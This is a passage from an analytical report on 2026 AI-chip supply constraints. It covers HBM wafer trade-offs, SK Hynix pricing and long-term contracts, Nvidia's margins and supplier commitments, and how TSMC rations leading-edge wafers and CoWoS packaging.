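Demand for HBM has grown faster than the number of accelerators because new designs generally carry more of it. Nvidia raised HBM per GPU by 50% from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, to 288 gigabytes, and kept it there for Rubin. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much as Rubin. AMD is also increasing HBM per GPU by 50% from the MI350 to the MI400, while Google's TPU v8AX and Amazon's Trainium3 use twelve-layer stacks, up from eight layers in their predecessors.

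The wafer ratio makes it possible to work out how much ordinary DRAM the industry gives up for each accelerator.

| Accelerator | HBM (gigabytes) | Wafer area per bit against ordinary DRAM | Ordinary DRAM given up (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 192 | about 3 times | about 580 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 | about 3 times | about 860 |
| Rubin | 288 | nearly 4 times | up to 1,150 |
| Rubin Ultra, as expected in March 2026 | about 1,150 | more than 4 times | more than 4,600 |

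A Rubin and a Blackwell Ultra hold the same amount of HBM, but the Rubin's HBM uses as much as a third more wafer area. Making the HBM for one Rubin means giving up 1,150 gigabytes of other memory, enough for 96 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

A Rubin GPU needs ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. Nvidia's standard rack has one Vera CPU for every two Rubins, and each CPU has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, or 768 gigabytes per Rubin. HBM therefore accounts for about 60% of the DRAM wafer area used for each GPU, and the CPU's memory accounts for the other 40%. If memory makers moved wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, Nvidia might get enough HBM but too little memory for its CPUs.

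### Passing the buyer's tests

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins, so the 11 gigabits a second per pin that Nvidia wanted would give about 2.8 terabytes a second. A stack that reaches only 9 gigabits a second per pin still works, but the memory maker has to find another customer for it. The amount of HBM4 that Nvidia can use therefore depends partly on the speed it chooses.

*需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) cites media reports that Nvidia quietly lowered its bandwidth requirement for HBM4 to relieve pressure on its supply chain. If the reports are right, Nvidia gained usable memory without anyone installing a new machine, and some of the earlier shortage came from the specification.

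Qualification decides which of the three memory makers gets the business, and their ranking can change quickly. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought SK Hynix and Samsung were making better progress than Micron towards the speed Nvidia wanted. By October, the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박. SK Hynix replied that its yields were among the best in the industry.

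SK Hynix began producing and shipping HBM4 in volume in the third quarter of 2026. It said it was shipping twelve-layer stacks on the schedule agreed with its main customers, and it expected HBM4 to overtake the older HBM3E in both volume and revenue in the fourth quarter. Its M15X plant in Cheongju, where it is expanding HBM4 production, was due to reach full capacity by the end of the year.

박 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "커스텀 HBM 중요해져…주요 고객과 프로젝트 진행* that customers received HBM4E samples in the second quarter and were still testing them in October. SK Hynix is also developing custom HBM, designed around one customer's accelerator. Custom HBM may perform better and use less power, but a memory maker will find it harder to resell if the customer cancels. It would also make it harder for a buyer to switch suppliers during a shortage.

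### Prices and profits in 2026

SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose 25% to 30% in the third quarter of 2026, after a similar rise in the second, for a combined increase of roughly 60%. The average covers HBM as well as ordinary DRAM, and SK Hynix attributed part of the third-quarter rise to selling more HBM4, which costs more than the previous generation. The price of any one product may therefore have risen by less.

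SK hynix's accounts also point to higher prices. SK hynix (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, puts the increases over a year earlier at 328% and 632%. Those figures imply that the company's operating margin rose from about 47% to 80%. They also imply that operating costs rose by about 63% while revenue more than quadrupled, so roughly 90% of the extra revenue was profit. If SK hynix had only sold more chips, its costs would have risen much more closely in line with its revenue.

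HBM prices moved later than those of ordinary DRAM because buyers and memory makers fix most HBM prices in annual negotiations. As a result, ordinary DRAM was earning margins close to or above those on contracted HBM in early 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. Until then, HBM had been more profitable, which gave memory makers a reason to move wafers to it.

A shortage of ordinary memory can hold back HBM production even when AI companies badly want more. Suppose, using invented prices, that a wafer can produce either 1,000 gigabytes of HBM or 4,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. If a contract fixes the HBM price at $20 a gigabyte and ordinary DRAM sells for $4, the wafer earns $20,000 as HBM and $16,000 as ordinary DRAM, so the maker prefers HBM. If the ordinary price then rises by 60%, to $6.40, the wafer earns $25,600 as ordinary DRAM. The HBM price would have to reach $25.60 to match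 that, before counting the cost of stacking.

At the same percentage margin, HBM earns more profit per wafer than ordinary DRAM because it costs more to make per wafer. A memory maker short of clean-room space cares about profit per wafer, so it may still have preferred HBM when the two margins first crossed. The incentive to switch to ordinary DRAM became strong only once DRAM's margin was well ahead.

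Ordinary DRAM seems to have been much more profitable than HBM by October. SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company had settled 2027 HBM prices and volumes with its main customers, and that this would significantly narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). A higher HBM price can narrow the gap only if ordinary DRAM is the more profitable of the two. Since Kim said the gap would narrow, not close, ordinary DRAM may still be more profitable in 2027.

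SK Hynix is expanding HBM4 anyway, because it has contracts with its customers and would risk losing those customers to Samsung if it cut back. But volumes for 2027 are largely settled, so an AI company that offers more money now will mostly be bidding for the extra output from new lines and better yields.

### What phones and PCs could give up

Memory makers could also free wafers for HBM by supplying less memory for phones, PCs and other consumer devices. Chiam and colleagues calculated how much DRAM would become available if consumer shipments fell by 10%, 25% or 50% in 2026. A 25% cut would free bits equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, but the same wafers would produce only about a quarter as many bits of HBM4. The last two columns below show the freed bits converted to HBM4.

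| Fall in consumer shipments | DRAM released (million gigabits) | Share of all DRAM demand | HBM4 from the same wafers (million gigabits) | Rubins it could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,076 | about 3% | about 2,800 | 1.2 million |
| 25% | 27,690 | about 7% | about 6,900 | 3.0 million |
| 50% | 55,390 | about 14% | about 13,800 | 6.0 million |

After conversion, the 25% case would add about 20% to the HBM supply. That is still enough for a lot of accelerators, but only if memory makers have the tools to add TSVs and stack the dies, and the stacks pass customers' tests.

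Memory makers had already assigned much of the smaller DRAM reserve. Chiam and colleagues expected consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and they believed Samsung had planned its production around a fall of that size. They assumed SK Hynix and Micron had done the same. Only a deeper fall would free more DRAM.

Server makers also compete for ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix's shipments of server DDR5, a type of ordinary DRAM, rose by more than 40% in the third quarter of 2026, while its total DRAM shipments rose by only about 10%. If server DDR5 made up more than a quarter of its DRAM shipments beforehand, its combined shipments of all other DRAM must have fallen. So some of the memory that phone and PC makers lose goes into servers and does not ease the HBM shortage.

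### How memory makers commit their output

A large buyer of HBM agrees the next year's volume and price with each memory maker, usually some months ahead. SK Hynix also has longer agreements that cover its other products. 권 (2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that fourteen customers, including large cloud companies, have signed them, normally for five years, and that some have asked for longer. Under the reported terms, the price follows the market within an agreed range, and customers pay deposits so that their purchase plans turn into real orders.

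These agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's total capacity for 2027 and 2028. On its October call, the company described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판*, points out that this second claim, unlike the first, includes volumes still under negotiation. SK Hynix said the negotiations were based on customers' specific purchase plans and would very probably lead to sales, but a customer can drop a plan much more easily than a contract.

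SK Hynix intends to keep long-term agreements at about half of its capacity and to use the rest flexibly as the market changes. That leaves some capacity for buyers without an agreement, probably at a higher price while the shortage lasts. The roughly 50% figure covers total capacity, including NAND flash storage as well as DRAM, so it is weak evidence of how much HBM any particular accelerator designer has secured.

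The deposits make the commitments more believable, within limits. Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay at least $100 million for memory that later costs $50 million on the open market. If it has paid a $20 million deposit and would lose nothing else, walking away saves it $30 million. With a $60 million deposit, walking away would cost more than staying in the contract. 권 does not give the size of SK Hynix's deposits or the lowest price in its agreed ranges, so it is hard to judge how well the agreements would survive a slump.

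Deposits also help explain who gets memory first. Nvidia and cloud companies with a lot of cash can sign for five years and pay in advance, while start-ups often cannot. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's supply agreements ran to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

### Eight layers instead of twelve

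DRAM prices alone don't show whether HBM, logic dies or packaging limits the number of accelerators. Reports that Nvidia is moving some products from twelve-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones are more useful. A designer normally wants as much memory as possible beside each GPU, because large models need it. If N3 wafers were the binding constraint, cutting the memory in each package would make the accelerators worse without increasing the number produced.

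SK Hynix, without naming Nvidia, said customers were turning to shorter stacks so they could build more accelerators from a limited supply of HBM. It also said HBM4E's higher-capacity dies would make up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers. In a Rubin with twelve-layer stacks, each die holds 3 gigabytes, so a stack holds 36 gigabytes. If an HBM4E die held 4 gigabytes, an eight-layer stack would hold 32 gigabytes.

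Shorter stacks are easier to make, so the change may have more to do with yields or speed. At 2026 prices, a designer might also cut memory to save money. SK Hynix had a reason to favor its own explanation, because investors had worried that fewer layers would mean lower sales. Still, the change fits a shortage of HBM better than a shortage of logic dies alone, and it suggests that HBM will limit at least some of Nvidia's output in 2027.

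The change also requires more base dies and more assembly and testing, because it spreads the same number of bits across more stacks. SK Hynix said it had accounted for both in its plans.

### What memory costs did to Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75% in the quarter that ended in July 2026. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Kress warned that the margin would fall because of "extreme pricing conditions in memory". She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in calendar 2027, which is roughly Nvidia's fiscal 2028.

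| Period | Gross margin expected in August | November result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2026 | 73.5–74.5% | 74.9% |
| November 2026–January 2027 | 71–72% | 71–72% |
| Fiscal 2028 | 72–73% | |

A fall in margin from 75% to 71.5% means that Nvidia's costs rise from $25 to $28.50 for every $100 of sales, an increase of 14%. On the $130 billion of revenue that Nvidia expects in the quarter ending in January, 3.5 points of margin are worth about $4.6 billion.

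Nvidia's August-to-October result was better than the forecast, with revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.9% on its own adjusted measure, or 74.8% under standard accounting rules. But the margin forecast for the following quarter was still the 71% to 72% that Kress had given in August, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcement. The cost of a part affects gross margin when the finished product is sold, which can be months after the memory maker raised its price. Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, so it may have spent the autumn using parts it had bought at lower prices.

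Nvidia's margin also reflects the cost of both HBM and the ordinary DRAM attached to its CPUs. Annual contracts had fixed most HBM prices for 2026, so ordinary DRAM probably caused much of the rise in costs late that year. The new HBM prices will affect costs in 2027. The margin is therefore better evidence of a general memory shortage than of a shortage of HBM specifically.

Kress said price increases to customers would take effect at the start of fiscal 2028 and help the margin recover a little. The increases pass part of the cost of memory on to cloud companies and, through them, to AI developers. This does not seem to have deterred them. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2028, but supply would allow growth of only about 70%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the 70% figure to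 75% in November. These figures are for revenue, so some of the growth will come from higher prices rather than more accelerators.

With a margin above 70%, Nvidia could pay much more for memory and still make money on each extra accelerator. The supply of memory, or of some other input, limits how many it can make. When an analyst asked in August which shortages were worst, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would not rank them. He said the entire supply chain was "challenged" and running at full capacity.

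### Could the shortage end in a glut?

Memory booms have often ended badly. When prices are high, every maker builds at once, the new fabs open two or three years later, and prices collapse if demand has slowed. SK Hynix went from large profits in 2021 to an operating loss in 2023. Hsiao (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that, for now, a business based on contracts and limited supply is replacing this pattern.

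The new contracts give memory makers some protection against a sudden drop in orders, because buyers have paid deposits and accepted a price range. SK Hynix also argued that more investment and more fabs no longer translate directly into more memory. HBM takes more steps and more wafer area than ordinary DRAM, and shrinking the circuits now adds fewer bits than before. SK Hynix expected the industry to supply only about 25% more DRAM in 2027, and cited forecasts that the large cloud companies would increase their capital spending by more than 60%. But part of that extra spending will go on higher memory prices, so demand for bits will grow more slowly than the budgets.

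SK Hynix says it will also control the pace of expansion. It is building its new fabs in Yongin and Cheongju earlier than planned, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install tools as demand requires (권 and 박). With a finished shell, the company can add capacity faster if demand holds up and wait if it doesn't. The plan depends on its competitors, though, because if SK Hynix leaves a clean room empty to support prices, Samsung and Micron gain the most by filling theirs. Chinese memory makers may also add to the supply.

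A lack of money is unlikely to stop memory makers from adding capacity. SK Hynix had 98.7 trillion won of net cash at the end of September, planned to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, and still expected to invest substantially more in 2027 than in 2026. Margins of 80% give every memory maker a strong reason to build, as in earlier booms.

The demand is also less certain than "sold out through 2029" suggests. Close to half of SK Hynix's capacity has no long-term contract, and the contracts for the rest let prices drop within agreed ranges. Some of the final demand comes from AI developers that, Kress said in August, are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support. If they had trouble raising money, cloud companies would need fewer servers. SK Hynix also has an incentive to forecast a shortage until 2030, because it wants customers to sign five-year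 contracts.

A glut looks unlikely in 2027, because buyers have agreed their HBM volumes and new clean rooms take years to build. It becomes more likely from 2028, when more of the new fabs open and more of the demand is only planned. In a glut, ordinary DRAM prices would probably fall first, because HBM prices change only when buyers and memory makers renegotiate. HBM would then again be the more profitable use of a wafer, so memory makers could offer AI developers more of it while the rest of their business was in trouble.

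## What TSMC's statements and the theory of rationing show about allocation

SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by roughly 60% over two quarters of 2026. TSMC also has far more demand than it can meet, but it has not raised its prices nearly as much. On TSMC's July 2026 earnings call, C.C. Wei said the company doesn't suddenly charge four or five times as much because its customers could not survive it. Analysts think that, at TSMC's prices, customers want 30% to 50% more leading-edge wafers than it can make, so TSMC can't allocate them by price alone and has to choose who gets them.

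### Why TSMC doesn't charge what the shortage would allow

The price of wafers might have to rise fourfold to end the shortage, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price, which economists call elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price rise cuts demand by about 0.5%. If customers wanted 40% more wafers than TSMC could make, the price would then have to roughly double to bring demand down to supply. With an elasticity of 0.25, it would have to rise almost fourfold. AI companies' demand probably responds weakly to price, because wafers are a small part of what a cloud company pays for an accelerator.

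Wei's reason for restraint applies to some customers more than others. Suppose TSMC's wafers account for a third of Nvidia's costs, which are about $25 per $100 of sales. Quadrupling the wafer price would raise those costs to $50 and cut Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to 50%. Nvidia could easily survive that, but a company that designs chips for cheap phones might not, especially while memory prices are rising too.

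TSMC could charge the two customers different prices, and may do so to some extent. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026) reports that in October, amid rumours of large price increases, Wei called wafer pricing flexible and said it depended on the production site and the technology. But charging more for wafers from costlier overseas fabs is very different from selling to the highest bidder.

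The long lead times are a better explanation. Once a chip designer has committed to a TSMC process, it has no quick alternative, so TSMC could demand most of the profit on the finished chip. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If TSMC did this, other designers would notice and take their next chips to Samsung or Intel, so it has reason to give up some revenue now to keep their future business. In April Wei described TSMC's policy in similar terms, calling customers partners and saying the company did not change its prices dramatically.

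Prices still rise. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% increase for CoWoS (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging brought in about 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, so a 20% rise would add only about 2% to total revenue, and it would hardly deter a customer with Nvidia's margins. According to supply-chain sources cited by Chen (2026) in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, TSMC asserted its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

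So far TSMC's accounts show little sign of shortage pricing. Its gross margin rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, but the company mainly credited lower costs, fuller factories and, in the first quarter, the exchange rate. In July Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%.

AI developers don't necessarily benefit when TSMC charges less than it could. Nvidia sells its accelerators at whatever price its customers will pay, so much of the money TSMC forgoes probably becomes profit for Nvidia.

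### How a shortage inflates orders

A simple way to divide scarce capacity is in proportion to orders. Suppose a supplier can make 100 units and two buyers each need 80. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160, it gets two thirds, or 67 units, and the honest buyer gets 33.

| First buyer orders | Second buyer orders | First buyer gets | Second buyer gets | Total orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
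| 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 160 |
| 160 | 80 | 67 | 33 | 240 |
| 160 | 160 | 50 | 50 | 320 |
| 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 400 |

When both buyers double their orders, each gets the same allocation as before, but the supplier sees demand of 320 instead of 160. If it builds capacity for 320, half will stand idle.

Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang analysed this "rationing game" in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). In their model, buyers don't know in advance how much the supplier will be able to make, and a buyer who expects proportional rationing does best by ordering more than it would if supply were certain. They also described how computer makers in the 1980s, fearing a DRAM shortage, placed duplicate orders with several suppliers and cancelled the rest once one supplier delivered.

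The risk of receiving everything it ordered limits how far a buyer will exaggerate, unless it can cancel for free. Suppose, in the example above, there is a 90% chance that capacity is 100 and a 10% chance that the supplier can fill every order. By ordering 160 instead of 80, the first buyer gains an average of 15 units that it needs and 8 that it doesn't. Exaggerating is profitable unless an unwanted unit costs the buyer almost twice as much as a needed one earns. If the chance of a shortage is only 50%, the buyer gains about 8 needed units and 40 unwanted ones, and exaggerating is usually a mistake. Buyers therefore have the most reason to exaggerate when everyone is sure that supply will be short, as in 2026.

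In *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999), Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere asked whether a supplier could use a better rule to keep buyers from ordering more than they need. One such rule divides capacity equally, but gives no buyer more than it ordered and shares what is left among the others. If capacity is 100 and two buyers need 80 and 30, the small buyer gets 30 and the large one gets 70. Neither can gain by ordering more than it needs.

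However, this rule would give a start-up as many wafers as Nvidia until the start-up had all it wanted, even if Nvidia could earn far more from them. Cachon and Lariviere proved that no rule can both make every buyer order honestly and maximise the buyers' combined profits. They also found that a rule buyers can exploit by exaggerating their orders can lead the supplier to build more capacity, which may leave buyers better off.

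The last result matters for TSMC because a customer that exaggerates its forecast may win a larger share of existing capacity and may also persuade TSMC to build more. TSMC pays for the new fabs, so a customer whose forecast proves too high bears only part of the cost. Wei said in July that pressure from customers was one of the main reasons for TSMC's higher capital spending.

### How TSMC checks what customers ask for

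TSMC has not published a formula for dividing its capacity. It said in April that it did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites", but this rules out very little, because the three companies most likely to complain would probably each define favouritism differently. Wei's answers in July gave a better idea of how TSMC allocates capacity.

He said he believed that every customer told him the truth about its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, so TSMC adds up their forecasts and then makes its own judgement. Ambition alone can make the combined forecast too high. If Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all sincerely expect to gain market share, at least one of them is wrong.

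Double counting can also make the total too high. Suppose a cloud company wants 100,000 accelerators and is talking to both Nvidia and AMD. If both include the order in their forecasts, TSMC sees demand for 200,000. This can happen without anyone lying, so a supplier would not catch it by looking for dishonest customers.

Discounting customers' total forecast protects TSMC from building too much, but it doesn't make customers more honest. If TSMC cut every forecast by a quarter and customers knew it, a customer that needed 80 units could ask for 107 and get 80 after the cut. The discount works better if it depends on how accurate each customer's past forecasts were. TSMC has not said whether it tracks this, but it very likely does.

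TSMC also asks its customers' customers, mainly the big cloud companies, what they plan to buy. This is a good way to find double counting, because Amazon or Microsoft knows how many accelerators it wants in total. It is less effective against exaggeration, because cloud companies want TSMC to build more capacity just as much as Nvidia does and, like Nvidia, don't pay for the fabs.

Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the buildings, locations and server racks of AI data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to examine construction and power supplies at American data centres, 张 reports, and it said the cloud companies were well prepared. Of the practices TSMC has described, these checks probably do the most to counter inflated orders, because a building with a power connection is expensive to fake.

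Even so, a half-built data centre is better evidence of total demand than of how TSMC should divide its wafers, because the same building could hold Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The checks also favour companies that already have land and power, since a developer without a site has nothing to show TSMC's teams. And if TSMC visits only the sites that cloud companies choose, its view of demand may be too optimistic.

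Long-term planning also makes it harder for customers to exaggerate their demand. Wei said it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product, prepare capacity and reach high volume, so TSMC has a good idea of each customer's future products. A customer that exaggerates has to keep its claims consistent with its designs, launch dates and memory orders. A firm order is also risky for a buyer that doesn't need it, because TSMC makes each wafer for one customer's chip and cannot sell it to another. Early forecasts carry much less risk for the buyer, but TSMC relies on them when it decides how many fabs to build.

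Wei said TSMC works with customers to balance wafers among CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators, which the industry calls "XPUs". All three use the same leading-edge processes. The balancing mainly prevents a customer from getting mismatched numbers of chips. A Rubin rack needs one Vera CPU for every two GPUs, so if Nvidia got N3 wafers for 200,000 GPUs but only 80,000 CPUs, it would have 40,000 GPUs it couldn't put into racks. A customer gains nothing by exaggerating its GPU orders if it doesn't also get the CPUs, but balancing can't prevent it from exaggerating its orders for both.

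Unlike some chip designers, TSMC does not invest in its customers' customers. Wei said in July that the company saw no need to do so. TSMC therefore has no direct financial reason to favour the accelerators that a particular AI developer uses.

TSMC's low prices work against all these checks. The more a customer earns on an accelerator above the cost of its wafer, the more it loses by getting too few wafers and the more it gains by exaggerating its orders. Lee and his colleagues recommended dividing scarce supply according to past sales instead of current orders, and limiting customers' freedom to cancel. Allocation by past sales would favour Nvidia, which already has by far the largest share of packaging.

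### Reported shares of CoWoS

Most published estimates of how TSMC divides CoWoS come from one bank, Morgan Stanley. It estimates demand at 1,479,000 wafers in 2026, up from 690,000 in 2025 and 370,000 in 2024. Nvidia accounts for 875,000 of the 2026 total, Broadcom for 290,000 and AMD for 130,000. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, accounts for 62,000, and another 26,000 for Amazon go through the design company Alchip.

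Earlier forecasts for 2026 were much lower. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate from July 2025. An undated research summary on the brokerage site Webull gives Nvidia a larger share of a smaller total.

| Estimate for 2026 | Total wafers | Nvidia | Broadcom | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025, via SemiMedia | 1,000,000 | 595,000 (60%) | not given | not given |
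| Webull, undated | about 830,000 (implied) | 550,000 (66%) | 110,000 (13%) | 7% |
| Morgan Stanley, later table | 1,479,000 | 875,000 (59%) | 290,000 (20%) | 130,000 (9%) |

All three estimates give Nvidia more than half, followed by Broadcom and AMD where they are listed. They disagree much more about Broadcom, with estimates ranging from 110,000 to 290,000 wafers. Broadcom helps several companies, including Google and Meta, design accelerators, so its estimated share depends on which of those projects an analyst expects to succeed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* avoids a Broadcom category by assigning the wafers for TPUs to Google. This is more useful for working out which developers will get accelerators, but it makes the two sets of shares hard to compare.

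Morgan Stanley calls the numbers both "demand" and "allocation", though the two differ in a shortage. If its capacity grows steadily from about 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, 19% fewer than Morgan Stanley's total. Outside packaging companies cover part of the difference. For instance, Morgan Stanley expects ASE and SPIL to handle 30,000 of Annapurna's 62,000 wafers. The rest may be demand that nobody can meet, in which case Nvidia's 59% is its share of demand rather than of allocation.

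Morgan Stanley says it compiled the numbers from checks with Asian suppliers. These suppliers may know how many parts a customer has asked for without knowing how many it will receive. If customers exaggerate their orders, the bank's estimates could be too high.

### Expected changes in 2027

Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank attributes this to demand for processors that run AI agents and to TSMC's growing capacity. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts AMD's demand at 530,000 wafers, four times as many as in 2026, and its share at about 20%. Because the growth comes from AMD's Venice server CPUs as well as its MI400 accelerators, AMD's share of CoWoS will overstate its share of AI computing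 power.

The forecast also implies more demand for packaging than TSMC can probably meet. If AMD's 530,000 wafers are 20% of demand, total demand is 2.65 million, or about 220,000 a month throughout 2027. Most forecasts have TSMC reaching 200,000 to 220,000 a month only at the end of that year. If its capacity grows steadily, TSMC could package roughly 2 million wafers in 2027. If it then cut every customer by the same proportion, AMD would get about 400,000, still three times its 2026 demand.

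A smaller share would not necessarily mean fewer accelerators for Nvidia. Half of 2 million wafers would be 1 million, more than Morgan Stanley's figure of 875,000 for 2026. Other customers can gain share without taking any of Nvidia's existing capacity, as long as TSMC keeps expanding quickly.

### N3 and the priority of AI over phones

The reports about N3 are vaguer and don't give wafer numbers for any customer. In September Chen cited supply-chain sources who said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, and that Annapurna was getting more N3 capacity because Amazon had increased its tape-outs (finished designs sent to the foundry for production).

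Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC gives AI customers priority over phone makers, and TSMC's revenue is consistent with this. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, rose from about $21.9 billion to $31.8 billion, while smartphone revenue rose from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. High-performance computing accounted for about nine tenths of TSMC's revenue growth over that period.

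Weak demand for phones could explain much of the same pattern. Wei said in April that high memory prices had slightly weakened the phone and PC markets, although expensive phones were selling well. TSMC might have moved wafers to AI customers because phone makers had ordered fewer. To show that AI has priority, one would need to find phone makers that wanted N3 wafers at TSMC's price and could not get them.

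TSMC's building plans are stronger evidence. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process that has already reached its planned size, but in April Wei said it was making an exception for N3 to meet demand from AI. So even if TSMC treats all its existing customers alike, it is building much of the new capacity to serve AI demand. Apple's continued prominence suggests that any loss falls mainly on smaller phone customers, who have less to offer TSMC.

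### What might explain TSMC's choices

At least five considerations could affect who gets capacity. Each would leave a different pattern in the data.

| Consideration | What should happen if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Revenue per wafer | Customers that also buy packaging and testing gain share, even if they ask late |
| Early commitment | Shares follow commitments made years before, and late requests get little at any price |
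| Technical readiness | Capacity moves when a customer finishes a design or falls behind schedule |
| Trust | Customers with accurate past forecasts get more of what they request |
| Keeping several customers alive | In a shortage, small customers lose a smaller fraction of their requests than Nvidia |

Nvidia's large share of packaging fits nearly every explanation of how TSMC allocates it, because Nvidia buys a lot, commits early, finishes its designs and has worked with TSMC for decades. Changes in customers' shares are more useful for telling the explanations apart.

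Annapurna got extra N3 wafers after its tape-outs increased, which suggests that technical readiness affects allocation. An earlier episode from the Blackwell generation suggests the same. According to a Morgan Stanley note described by Wccftech, AMD and Broadcom gave up CoWoS-S capacity because of weaker demand, and Nvidia had it converted to CoWoS-L. Unlike AMD and Broadcom, Nvidia had a product ready to use the capacity. The episode also shows why customers are tempted to exaggerate their needs in a shortage. If another customer is waiting for the capacity, TSMC loses little when someone gives it back, so it has little reason to impose a heavy penalty.

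Morgan Stanley's forecasts offer some support for early commitment. Between July 2025 and the later table, the bank raised its estimate of 2026 demand by 479,000 wafers and assigned 280,000 of them, or 58%, to Nvidia. That is close to the 60% share it had already assigned Nvidia, which is consistent with customers dividing the extra capacity by an existing agreement. But an analyst with no information about the extra wafers might also have divided them by the old shares.

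The later table also lists changes from the bank's previous estimate, and most of these late changes were outside TSMC. Nvidia's and Broadcom's numbers didn't change. Annapurna gained 12,000 wafers, 10,000 of them at ASE and SPIL, and Marvell lost 20,000, all at ASE and SPIL. MediaTek was the exception, gaining 20,000 at TSMC and losing 10,000 at Amkor. These estimates are what one would expect if customers had reserved TSMC's own lines well in advance.

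AMD's expected share gain in 2027 might reflect TSMC's wish to keep several strong customers, or just the rapid growth of AMD's own demand. A foundry that depends on one buyer has less bargaining power, and Wei said in April that he wanted customers to succeed in their markets. When an analyst asked in July about TSMC's growing dependence on its five largest customers, Wei said it did not concern him and pointed to the many new companies in AI. His answer is weak evidence about whether TSMC was holding Nvidia back, because he would have been unlikely to tell investors if it were.

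Revenue per wafer is harder to judge. An N3 wafer for Nvidia usually also brings TSMC packaging revenue, while one for a phone chip often brings no CoWoS revenue. But Wei welcomed Intel's packaging as a way to sell more wafers, which suggests that TSMC doesn't insist on earning as much as possible from each one. Trust is even harder to judge because TSMC doesn't publish how accurate each customer's forecasts have been.

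Executives' statements, made with investors and customers listening, can't settle the matter. In April Wei said TSMC planned its capacity to meet customers' demand and not because of competitors. In July he said TSMC considered the competition "every time" it thought about business. Both answers may be sincere, but they suggest different reasons for TSMC's expansion. The contracts might show what each customer requested, when it committed and what it agreed to pay, but they are secret.

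On the available evidence, early commitment and technical readiness seem to matter most. They are hard to separate, because a company that commits years in advance is usually the one with a finished design when the capacity opens. A rich customer that arrived late would be a better test, and Tesla may be one. In April an analyst at JP Morgan suggested that Tesla had turned to Samsung, and to plans for its own Terafab, mainly because TSMC was full. Wei replied that capacity was very tight and that new fabs took time to build, and he did not offer Tesla wafers at a higher price.

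## What buyers' accounts show about who gets the chips

A company that wants a large share of the 2028 accelerator supply has to commit to it years ahead, which few can afford. By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. It was also investing in the developers that use its chips and guaranteeing part of their rent. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. Developers without a rich backer mostly rent what is left, at prices that rose sharply in 2026.

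### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its sales.

| End of | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Revenue that quarter ($ billion) | Commitments ÷ quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 57.0 | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 81.6 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 279 | 96.2 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 390 | 115.8 | 3.4 |

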